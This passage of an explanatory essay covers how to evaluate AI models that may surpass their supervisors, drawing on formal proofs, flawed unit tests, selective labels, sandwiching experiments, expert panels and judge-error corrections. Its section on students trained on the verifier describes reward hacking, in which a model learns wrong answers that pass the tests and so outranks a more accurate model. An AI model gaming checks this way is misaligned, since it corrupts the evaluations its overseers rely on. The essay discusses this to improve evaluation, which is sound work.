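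Failures are much harder to interpret than successes, because a model may find the right argument but be unable to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. The extra work varies a lot. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives OpenAI's figures for the Navier–Stokes solution as 88 hours to develop it and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. The four scores of 0% show that those models produced no checked proof within the budget, but the models may have had some of the ideas.

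GPT-6 Astra's two official solutions are strong evidence that it can solve some problems that people had tried and failed to solve. They can't show that it is a better mathematician overall, because people score zero by construction on a set of unsolved problems, and the model has no chance to fail where people have succeeded. An evaluator who wants to compare their overall accuracy also has to test the model on problems that people can solve.

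People label problems as open, and they can be wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, did not know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Finding them was useful, but it was not evidence that the model could prove anything new.

Open problems also go out of date as they are solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single release by OpenAI. The five models' training data ended too early to include any of these solutions, but later models may have been trained on them. Epoch AI suggests comparing models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. For a model trained on data up to November, that would leave at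 most 51.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents them as new results on open problems. An evaluator can't treat the whole collection as proved, because only part of it has gone through a proof checker.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 results, or about 156, have a complete Lean proof, which leaves about 216 without one.

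| | Approximate number | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Lean proof | 156 | Whether the formal statement matches the original problem |
| No complete Lean proof | 216 | The whole written argument, as well as the statement |

Four days after the release, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. So even the statements in the first group, though proved, might not have been the intended ones. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

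The unchecked manuscripts contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one sign error led to all three withdrawals. It broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more papers, in some cases to repair proofs. Three withdrawals out of 722 are not an estimate of the error rate, since experts had read very few of the papers by then. To estimate it, an evaluator should draw whole families of manuscripts at random and have specialists read them, because one mistake can spread to several manuscripts in a family.

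Formalizing the proofs will take time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that in late November still only about 42% of the results had one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

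The success rate is also uncertain. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so even if all 372 results hold up, the model made progress on roughly 9%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell whether it failed on the hardest problems or on ones that specialists would find routine. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, so the 9% would partly reflect questions it chose. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, but a few of the most prominent ones did not.

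Even so, 156 machine-checked results would be far more evidence of performance beyond the human record than the two official solutions on Epoch AI's test. The test has the advantage of a fixed list of problems and a known budget.

### Tests that reject correct work and tests that accept wrong work

Programmers check software with *unit tests*, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with what the programmer expects. Unit tests take less work to write than formal proofs, but they are much weaker because they cover only the chosen inputs. Suppose two students each write a program to identify leap years, one using the calendar's full rule and the other checking only whether the year is divisible by four.

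| Test suite | Program that follows the calendar | Program that divides by four |
|---|---|---|
| 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024, with correct answers | Passes | Passes |
| The same, plus 1900 with the answer "common" | Passes | Fails |
| The same, plus 1900 with the answer "leap" | Fails | Passes |

The shortest suite accepts wrong work because it includes no year for which the two rules differ. The last suite, which the clerk might have written, also rejects correct work. Running the tests by machine does not remove the clerk's error.

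The two kinds of mistake distort a score in different ways. Let *a* be the student's true accuracy, *r* the fraction of its correct work that the tests reject and *w* the fraction of its wrong work that they accept. Then

score = (1 − r)a + w(1 − a)

If the tests reject 10% of correct work and accept 5% of wrong work, a perfect student scores 90% and a student that is always wrong scores 5%. A student with a true accuracy of 70% would score 64.5%, with 63% from correct work that passes and 1.5% from wrong work that passes.

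OpenAI found many overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model must fix a fault in real software. Its audit, published in February 2026, covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions, which is 16% of the full set even if all the other problems are sound. A model whose score stops rising between 80% and 90% may therefore have already solved all the fair problems. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, another test of software engineering, and found about 30% of its tasks faulty.

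The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered problems that models often failed. Tests that accept wrong work make a problem look easy, so the audit was poorly suited to finding them. As with an answer key, an evaluator should also have experts check a random sample of the accepted answers.

Some mathematical benchmarks use verifiers that don't require a full proof. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two that ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or a formula, that a program can test. HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value matches a reference number to high precision. A wrong formula might also match, so the benchmark's creators describe accepted formulas as conjectures. A student could also submit the reference number itself, so a language model has to screen for that. Two problems were removed from the second benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, in July 2026 because their verifiers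 could not reliably recognise correct solutions. Both benchmarks also include problems that may have no solution of the required form, in which case a student can only fail.

#### Students trained on the verifier

Developers now train models directly on the verdicts of tests and checkers. Yang and colleagues describe this as the foundation of recent progress in mathematics and code, and list *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task, among its risks. The verifier is then the supervisor, so a student trained on its verdicts can learn which wrong answers pass, and those answers will also pass when the same tests are used to evaluate it.

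Suppose training has taught a student with a true accuracy of 60% to write wrong programs that pass the tests 40% of the time. The tests still reject 10% of its correct programs, so it scores 54% + 16% = 70%. The student with a true accuracy of 70%, which never trained on these tests, scores 64.5% and ranks lower. Adding more problems with the same kind of test would only confirm the wrong ranking. The evaluator needs independently written tests that the developer has never used for training.

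A good proof checker accepts almost no wrong proofs, so it leaves far less to exploit. A student trained on its verdicts can still learn to exploit a badly formalised statement.

### Winning against the players who supplied the data

Game results can show that a student is better than its teachers without anyone judging the moves. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network similar to a language model to predict moves from transcripts of people's chess games. The model sometimes played better than every player in the data.

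They trace this to low-temperature sampling. *Temperature* controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable move, and at low temperature it rarely does. Suppose that in a position 40% of the players play the best move, and the rest split evenly between three mistakes. A model that copies the players' frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time. At low temperature, the same model plays it almost every time, because each mistake is less common. Yet its move would match a randomly chosen player's only 40% of the time, so an agreement score would make it look poor.

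The effect depends on the players making different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same mistake, the low-temperature model nearly always makes it and plays worse than the average player. In chess, the evaluator can detect this because the model loses games, whereas a test key made from the same players' moves would mark the mistake as correct.

Programs that learned chess by playing against themselves had overtaken the best humans years before the 2024 experiment. The experiment is more relevant here because those programs had no human supervisor to surpass. Yang and colleagues survey the rewards used to train reasoning models, which have since come to include game outcomes alongside test results and acceptance by a proof checker.

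Measuring the difference takes more games than one might expect. Chess ratings translate a rating advantage of D points into an expected share of the points:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An advantage of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of games, if none are drawn. A model that wins 64 out of 100 games could plausibly be about 30 to 180 points stronger than its opponents. The result also depends on the opponents, because a model may have learned to exploit a weakness that only some players have. Winning a game can't supply a gold label for any particular move, because the result reflects the whole game.

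### Predictions and facts on record

Researchers can grade predictions against later events in the same way. The comparison of heart-scan software with clinicians used deaths during follow-up to determine whose measurements were more informative.

Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, applied the idea to research findings. Their test, BrainBench, shows two versions of an abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, the original and one with a substantially different result, such as a decrease where the study found an increase. The person or model has to pick the original. The grader doesn't need to be good at predicting experiments, because the experiment has already been done.

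The language models did better than the experts. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, a follow-up on combining their judgments, describes the models' lead as large. It used 100 cases that GPT-4 had altered, because the lead was smaller on those. The 171 experts judged three cases each, or about five judgements per case, so the comparison measures individual experts under test conditions, not what a team could work out with time. The models are now old, but an evaluator can repeat the test on newer ones with abstracts published after their training data ended.

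BrainBench is less independent of human judgement than it looks, because its gold labels are the results that neuroscientists published, and some published results are wrong. Like the model that learned the clerk's rule, a model that has learned what neuroscientists tend to report would score well even where the whole field is mistaken. Replication results would be better labels, but they exist for far fewer studies.

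Evaluators can use recorded facts to grade models on tasks that people do badly. For example, people struggle to tell a blogger's age from a post, but the blogger's profile may list it. If the profiles are accurate, an evaluator can check whether a student model beats human labellers.

Such records matter even more when a student has trained without outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes *internal coherence maximisation*, a method that starts with a model's own answers to a set of questions and resolves any contradictions between them. It then splits the questions into groups and has the model relabel each group after training on the others. Finally, it trains the model on the new labels and repeats the process, so the labels gradually become easier to predict from one another.

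*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that the method has matched training on ground-truth labels. Establishing this required a comparison with independent answers, because labels can be perfectly coherent and still wrong. For example, a clerk who labels every year divisible by four a leap year is consistent but wrong about 1900.

### Outcomes missing because of a decision

Many outcomes are recorded only if somebody makes a particular decision. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a hospital gets a biopsy result only if a doctor orders the biopsy. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. It matters here because the decision-maker is often the supervisor whom the student may have surpassed.

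Suppose a doctor examines 1,000 patients, orders biopsies for 300 and sends 700 home. The biopsies find cancer in 150. Of the patients sent home, 50 also have cancer, but nobody knows it. Two students then predict who has cancer.

| | Student C | Student D |
|---|---|---|
| Right among the 300 with a biopsy | 255 | 270 |
| Right among the 700 sent home | 685 | 650 |
| Score on recorded outcomes only | 85% | 90% |
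| Score if everyone sent home counts as healthy | 90% | 97% |
| True accuracy | 94% | 92% |

Student D calls all 700 healthy, as the doctor did, and so misses the 50 cancers. Student C flags 55 of the 700, of whom 45 have cancer and 10 do not. Student C is better overall, but only because of its results on patients with no recorded outcome. Among the patients with a biopsy, it does worse than Student D.

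Filling the gap by counting everyone without a cancer diagnosis as healthy makes the distortion worse, because it puts the doctor's decisions back into the answer key. Student C then loses marks for the 45 cancers it caught, and Student D gains marks for repeating the doctor's 50 errors. A database that records "no cancer found" for people nobody tested has the same problem, and the evaluator may not notice without asking how each entry was made.

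Leaving the 700 patients out is more honest, but the result then applies only to the kind of patient the doctor found suspicious. If the evaluator makes no assumptions about those 700, Student C's accuracy on all the patients could be anywhere from 25.5% to 95.5%.

Statistical corrections can sometimes help when outcomes are missing. An evaluator can give more weight to biopsied patients who resemble those the doctor sent home. This fails if the doctor relied on something that isn't in the data, such as how ill a patient looked. If the hospital assigns patients to doctors more or less at random, the evaluator can instead use the patients of a doctor who orders biopsies for nearly everyone, since few of those patients' outcomes are missing.

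The most reliable remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes, for example by inviting patients back for a scan. The evaluator doesn't need all 700 to find out which student is better, because the students differ only on the 55 whom Student C flagged. C is right on 45 of them and D on 10. That gives C a lead of 35 patients, compared with D's lead of 15 among those with a biopsy.

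## Having stronger experts label a held-out set

Many expert judgements can't be checked by machine and never get a recorded outcome, such as whether a lawyer drafted a clause well or whether a summary of forty papers was fair. For these tasks, the best available gold labels often come from people who know more than the supervisor. For example, if general practitioners labelled the training data, specialists can label the test set.

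### The sandwich design

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed experiments of this kind, called *sandwiching*. The experimenter picks a task on which a model could do better than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group supervises the model and tries to match what the more capable group could achieve. In Cotra's examples, people who can't code supervise a coding model, people who know little about physics or economics supervise a model that answers questions about the subject, and people who speak only French or only English supervise a model that translates between the two. In the comments on the post, Cotra agreed that the experts should not contribute training data.

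The non-experts are the supervisor and the model is the student. The experts provide the gold labels once the non-experts have finished. The non-experts may revise their approach as often as they like, but they must decide for themselves when the model is good enough.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version. They hired five people for each of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of questions from school, university and professional exams. QuALITY's questions are about stories of around 5,000 words, and the participants had only five minutes per question. The participants answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and another 100 without it.

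| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, the average participant closed 55% of the accuracy gap between unaided participants and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. These figures use the PGR formula with the experts' accuracy as the ceiling.

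The experiment left out some of the difficulty of real supervision. Bowman and colleagues graded with the tests' existing answer keys, so no experts took part. The 90% for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of experts would score. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor could not. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one participant from each group who had beaten the model without help. This kept the model between the two groups, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help.

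The participants' confidence could not replace expert grading. On the 84 MMLU questions where their combined vote was most certain, they were right only 81% of the time. They sometimes accepted false claims from the model because it sounded confident and they didn't know enough to object.

A sandwich experiment can measure how close weaker supervisors bring a model to expert level, but it can't measure performance above that level. A model that has surpassed the experts is marked wrong wherever it correctly disagrees with their labels, the same problem that arises with the supervisor's labels. The evaluator then needs labels from someone more accurate than the experts.

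### When experts disagree with the key

GPQA, first released in 2023, is a test of 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with full web access spent over 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%.

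That leaves plenty of room for a sandwich experiment, but 65% is low for people answering questions in their own field. Either the experts or the answer key must often have been wrong. GPQA's creators investigated this using comments from the two experts who answered each question, as one of the creators explains in a note published by NYU. In a quarter of the cases where an expert's answer differed from the question writer's, the expert admitted or described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%, so up to 26% of the questions may be flawed.

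The NYU note suggests using 74% as a ceiling. Higher scores suggest more scientific knowledge up to that point, but above it models would increasingly gain marks by predicting question writers' mistakes. Models can predict these mistakes because a flawed question can still draw consistent answers. One physics question had a wrong coefficient and treated Kraus operators, which describe how a quantum state changes, as a property of the state itself. The first expert still chose the writer's answer, and a physicist who later contacted the creators could also tell which option was right.

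An evaluator who relies on this ceiling could overlook a student that is better than the experts. Some of the 26% may be sound questions that an expert got wrong without realising it. A student that answered them correctly would score above 74% because it knew more than the experts, but the evaluator would attribute the extra marks to good guesses about the question writers' mistakes. The evaluator would have to regrade those questions to tell whether the marks came from knowledge or from guessing.

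Evaluators mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. For each question, either both experts agreed with the writer, or one did and the other made a clear mistake. The note's author thinks few of these questions are flawed but had not measured the rate. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later had 20 new experts review the subset and marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable. The true figure may be higher, because the reviewers read worked solutions that argued for the writer's answer.

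Diamond is also poorly suited to detecting a student that surpasses experts. Its questions were chosen because experts had answered them correctly, apart from obvious slips, so few of them give a student a chance to correct the experts.

### Making expert labels trustworthy

Expert labels are expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, at almost $100 an hour for roughly two hours of work per question. That money would be wasted if the experts influenced one another or deferred to the model.

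Each expert should answer alone before any discussion and, like the regrader in an audit, before seeing the student's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people working with an AI system do worse if they see its answer and reasoning before trying the problem themselves.

Part of *FindTheFlaws* suggests how strong this effect could be. Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 difficult medical exam questions and assess a long answer by GPT-4, which they could read while working out their own. Of GPT-4's answers to the 222 questions the researchers considered reliable, 160 were wrong, and the clinician who served as the human baseline recognised only 44% of those as wrong. Some clinicians may have made the same mistakes without seeing GPT-4's answer, but its fluent argument for the wrong answer can't have helped them spot the errors.

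Graders' beliefs about the source of an answer can also affect their judgments. After the first 149 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did poorly on this set. One clinician, who had agreed with the model 69% of the time, agreed with it 58% of the time on the rest. The others' rate of agreement hardly changed. This is weak evidence, since the later questions were different and may have been easier to judge. Still, the evaluator can easily hide the source by showing the student's and the supervisor's final answers in random order, without the explanations that would reveal which is which.

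Experts should also write down their reasons. GPQA could separate experts' mistakes from possible flaws in the questions only because the experts had left comments. In the Kraus operators case, the second expert's comment identified faulty wording that the first expert's matching answer had not revealed.

When experts still disagree, the evaluator can ask another expert to decide or leave the problem out. Recchia and colleagues did both. For 648 programming problems, two programmers judged each proposed solution, and a lecturer with a PhD in computer science settled 32 disputed cases. For model-written arguments about medicine and the constructed language Lojban, two reviewers checked every sentence. The researchers excluded the 20% of surgery sentences and 16% of Lojban sentences to which only one reviewer objected. Excluding disputed items makes the remaining labels more reliable but the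 test easier, so the evaluator should report how many items they excluded.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* that another adjudicator might have decided the same case differently, so the evaluator shouldn't record a two-to-one decision as unanimous.

### Experts as auditors

Even careful experts can be unreliable when they check a difficult claim from scratch. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author in the field and checked reports about their own research questions. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were sentences from the reports in which the researchers had planted an error, such as reversing cause and effect or crediting a finding to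 the wrong source.

The specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden tests. Since 120 of the 143 tests contained planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The result therefore mostly shows how often experts miss errors in plausible text, and is weak evidence of their accuracy on an ordinary mix of claims.

Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent check the same claims and present evidence wherever its verdict differed from the current label. The experts' new job was to compare the agent's case with the existing one and decide whether to change the label. The first round of these audits raised accuracy on the hidden tests to 80.4%.

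| Expert's first label | Agent's verdict | Label after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The experts judged the agent's objections well, accepting 32 of the 40 correct ones and rejecting 19 of the 23 mistaken ones, even though they had missed nearly 40% of the answers on their own. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a summary by members of the team, suggests this is because an expert working from scratch has to find the evidence as well as interpret it, whereas an auditor can concentrate on comparing two specific cases.

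The audit changed none of the 16 labels that the expert and the agent both got wrong, because it only covers labels on which they disagree. Two more rounds with stronger agents brought accuracy to 90.9%, so a new agent can expose some errors that the previous agent shared with the experts, but not the errors that it also shares with them.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the auditor's role. The audits increased expert time by about half, and no comparison group spent that extra time rechecking claims without an agent. The last agent also used GPT-5, a stronger model than the earlier agents used. But the way experts handled the agent's mistaken objections shows that they did more than copy it.

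An evaluator who borrows this method should be careful about which models can challenge the answer key. If only the student under test can, its score will be inflated, as it is when an evaluator rechecks only the answers marked wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions may also gradually fit the labels to the habits of the agents and auditors. They plan a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels.

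### Scores by level of agreement

When several experts have labelled every problem, the evaluator can report the student's score separately for problems where the experts agreed and problems where they disagreed. Elangovan and colleagues recommend this because disagreement among the experts can make a weak model look as good as an expert.

Suppose the answer key is the majority label, and any one expert gives that label with probability *p*. An expert's expected score is then *p*. If the panel usually splits three to two, *p* is 0.6, so a new expert would score about 60%. If *p* is 0.9, the expert would score about 90%. A coin-flipper would score about 50% in both cases, so a test with many split decisions narrows the score gap between good and bad judges.

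Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists supplied the answer key, and three others served as the human comparison. The results below are for judging whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker.

| Radiologists who agreed on the label | X-rays | Accuracy of the other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
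| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

Google's Gemini 3 was 5 points behind the radiologists on the most disputed X-rays and 26 points behind on the unanimous ones. An evaluator who tested it only on disputed cases might have concluded that it was nearly as good as the radiologists.

The paper's most dramatic result, on enlarged hearts, is much less secure. Elangovan and colleagues compared F1 scores, which combine the share of real cases a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive calls that are correct. Gemini 3 trailed by only 0.02 overall but by 0.35 on the unanimous X-rays. Only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so one or two different answers would change the gap considerably.

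The comparison experts must not have helped write the answer key. Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 200,000 mammograms for which they had no separate doctors to compare. They represented a human reader by picking one of the doctors' labels used to make the key. When both doctors agreed, this reader automatically scored 100%, so the score does not measure how a new doctor would have done on those cases.

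They advise evaluators to separate scores by agreement whenever the overall score is below 80%. In one argument for this rule of thumb, they mistakenly put the chance that a coin-flipper scores at least 80% on 30 yes-or-no problems at 2%. It is about 0.07%, while the chance of scoring at least 70% is about 2%. The breakdown requires no extra labels, so an evaluator may as well always report it.

The method has a more serious problem when the student may be better than the experts. It treats the majority label as correct, so if all five radiologists learned the same misreading, a student that reads those X-rays correctly is marked wrong on the cases where the labels look most certain. Restricting the test to unanimous problems would also discard many of the hard ones, where a better student could outperform the experts.

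### Grading only the disagreements

If the evaluator only needs to know whether the student beats its supervisor, experts need to grade just a random sample of the questions on which the two disagree, since matching answers get the same score. The evaluator can find these questions without any expert labels by comparing the two sets of answers.

Suppose that every problem has two possible answers, and student and supervisor disagree on 15% of the hard set. Experts grade 100 randomly chosen disagreements without knowing whose answer is whose, and they side with the student on 64. The student's estimated gain is

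0.15 × (0.64 − 0.36) = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points

The margin of error comes mainly from the 64%, which has a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 0.048 and a 95% margin of about ±0.094. Every point added to the student's share is subtracted from the supervisor's, so the margin on the gain is 2 × 0.15 × 0.094, or about 2.8 percentage points. The student is therefore between about 1.4 and 7.0 points better.

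Other results from 100 graded disagreements would give these estimates:

| Experts side with the student on | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0 points | −2.9 to 2.9 |
| 55 | 1.5 points | −1.4 to 4.4 |
| 61 | 3.3 points | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| 64 | 4.2 points | 1.4 to 7.0 |
| 80 | 9.0 points | 6.6 to 11.4 |

If experts instead graded a random sample of the whole hard set, they would need to grade about 715 problems to reach the same precision as in the example. The student and supervisor would give the same answer on about 85% of those problems.

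The result barely constrains the student's absolute accuracy. The student is right on 64% of the disagreements, or 9.6% of the hard set. It could be right on any share of the 85% where it agrees with the supervisor, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 9.6% to 94.6%. The supervisor's accuracy is 4.2 points lower than the student's throughout this range. Experts also have to grade some of the agreements to narrow the range and find shared errors.

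Random mistakes by the experts make the student's gain look smaller. For example, the experts might pick the wrong side in 10% of cases, regardless of which side is right. If they decide for the student in 64 of 100 cases, the student was actually right in about 67.5, and its gain is 5.3 points instead of 4.2. The evaluator can estimate the experts' error rate by mixing in problems with known answers.

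Some disagreements have no clear answer, and the evaluator should count them for neither side. Huang and colleagues reviewed the cases in which their fact-checking agent disagreed with the labels of an existing dataset, Factcheck-Bench. After blinded regrading, the agent's estimated accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. But they no longer counted the agent's errors on claims that proved ambiguous or impossible to verify. Excusing those errors is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the agent was right. If experts side with the student on 50 of 100 disagreements, with the supervisor on 30 and with neither on 20, the gain in the example is 0.15 × (0.50 − 0.30), or 3 percentage points.

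### Experts who share the supervisor's beliefs

All these designs fail if the experts hold the same false beliefs as the supervisor. A senior clerk who was taught the same wrong leap-year rule as the first clerk will also mark 1900 as a leap year, and people will trust the senior clerk's label more.

Mistakes that the experts share with the supervisor always favour the supervisor, unlike random mistakes. Suppose the student is right on 80 of the 100 graded disagreements, a gain of 9 points. If the experts share the supervisor's mistake on 25 of those 80, they side with the student on only 55, and the estimated gain falls to 1.5 points. If they share it on 40, the student appears to be 3 points worse than its supervisor.

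The most direct remedy for shared errors is to use experts who were trained differently. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* were mostly trained to British standards, whereas the exam questions assumed American practice. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell how many of these were mistakes by the clinicians, mistakes in the key or differences in national practice. They had also chosen questions on which GPT-4 mostly disagreed with the key, which would tend to select questions with wrong answers in the key as well as hard ones. A panel trained only in America might have agreed with the key more often without being any more correct.

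A second reviewer can also show that a question has no single right answer. One Lojban reviewer objected to 18 questions because both options broke a rule of sentence construction. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. Recchia and colleagues kept these questions but marked them so that other researchers could leave them out.

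More time helps experts who would otherwise miss something they could have found. Participants in the QuALITY experiment answered 49% of the questions correctly with five minutes each, while the published accuracy for readers without a time limit is 93.5%. The answers were in the story, and the main obstacle was reading it. More time helps much less when someone lacks the relevant knowledge or is sure of a wrong answer. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each exam question, with internet access, and still matched the answer key only 51% to 59% of the time.

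Better tools can help with both problems, provided they bring in outside evidence. A calendar program would correct the senior clerk. A language model that searches the literature may find a study the expert didn't know about, but if it learned from the same textbooks as the expert, it may confirm the mistake. For problems that no single expert can fully answer, specialists may still be able to rule out some of the options.

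Before trusting the panel, the evaluator can test whether its experts share the supervisor's mistaken beliefs. Huang and colleagues' hidden tests were meant to measure carelessness and oversight, but the same technique works for specific misconceptions. The evaluator lists mistakes that the supervisor is known or suspected to make, finds problems that test for them and have answers established by a proof or a reliable record, and mixes these in with the other problems. For the senior clerk, problems about 1900 and 2100 would be enough.

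Where no such problems exist, two expert panels with different training can grade the same disagreements between the student and the supervisor. If one panel sides with the student on 64 of 100 problems and the other on 80, the panels reached opposite verdicts on at least 16. Their written reasons for those verdicts are the best place to look for a belief that one panel shares with the supervisor.

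## Estimating accuracy with few or no gold labels

A panel of experts may produce only a few hundred gold labels, while a language model can cheaply grade a hundred thousand answers. Evaluators would therefore like to supplement a small gold sample with model grades, or do without gold labels altogether. Every method for doing this relies on an assumption about how graders err in place of the missing labels, and most of those assumptions fail when errors are shared.

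### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Suppose a language model acts as judge, reading each of the student's answers and accepting or rejecting it. Let θ be the student's true accuracy, s the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and α the chance that it accepts a wrong one. By the same relation as for unit tests, the share of answers the judge marks correct, r, is

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Solving this for the accuracy gives

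θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models. If the judge accepts 72% of the student's answers, including 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the student's accuracy is (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.70.

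Suppose a new student argues more convincingly for its wrong answers, so that the judge accepts 45% of them. If the judge again marks 72% correct, this student's accuracy is only (0.72 − 0.45) / (0.90 − 0.45) = 0.60. An evaluator who still used the old α of 30% would report 70%. A student can also improve its corrected score without becoming more accurate. If its accuracy stays at 70% while α rises from 30% to 45%, the judge marks 76.5% correct, and correcting with the old α gives 77.5%.

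*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction because it remains unbiased when the test data differ from the data used to measure the judge's errors. That would let an evaluator measure s and α once and reuse them for every new student. But Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the guarantee requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it.

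Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice biology questions with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were as follows.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw marks | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same s and α for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
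| Correction with separate s and α for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |

The shared correction made the error much worse, and its narrow interval would have convinced most readers that Gemma was behind. The difference s − α (Youden's J) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Because the formula divides by s − α, a small difference turns small mistakes in the error rates into large mistakes in the estimated accuracy.

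Fiedler recommends measuring s − α separately for each model before sharing a correction between them. This check can reveal that sharing would be misleading, but passing it doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models had no clear difference in s − α and were only 0.3 points apart in accuracy. With the shared correction, Gemma's estimated accuracy was still 8.9 points lower than the other model's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

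Sometimes an evaluator can only bound the judge's errors. If α lies between 30% and 45% in the example, the evaluator can only report a range from 60% to 70%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's rates of correct and mistaken acceptance in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, and an extension lets these rates vary between kinds of output.

#### What the correction costs

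Measuring s and α on each student's own answers avoids the problem of sharing, but it takes gold labels. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate when the judge has graded M answers and the gold labels cover n₁ right and n₀ wrong ones:

variance ≈ [r(1 − r)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/n₀] / (s − α)²

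Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers from the first student, whose accuracy is 70%, and experts label another 200, of which 140 are right and 60 wrong. The corrected estimate has a 95% margin of about ±8.3 points. Counting the right answers among the 200, without using the judge, would give a margin of ±6.4 points. Adding the judge's 10,000 grades makes the estimate less precise because the correction uses the gold labels only to measure the judge and ignores their direct evidence of the student's accuracy.

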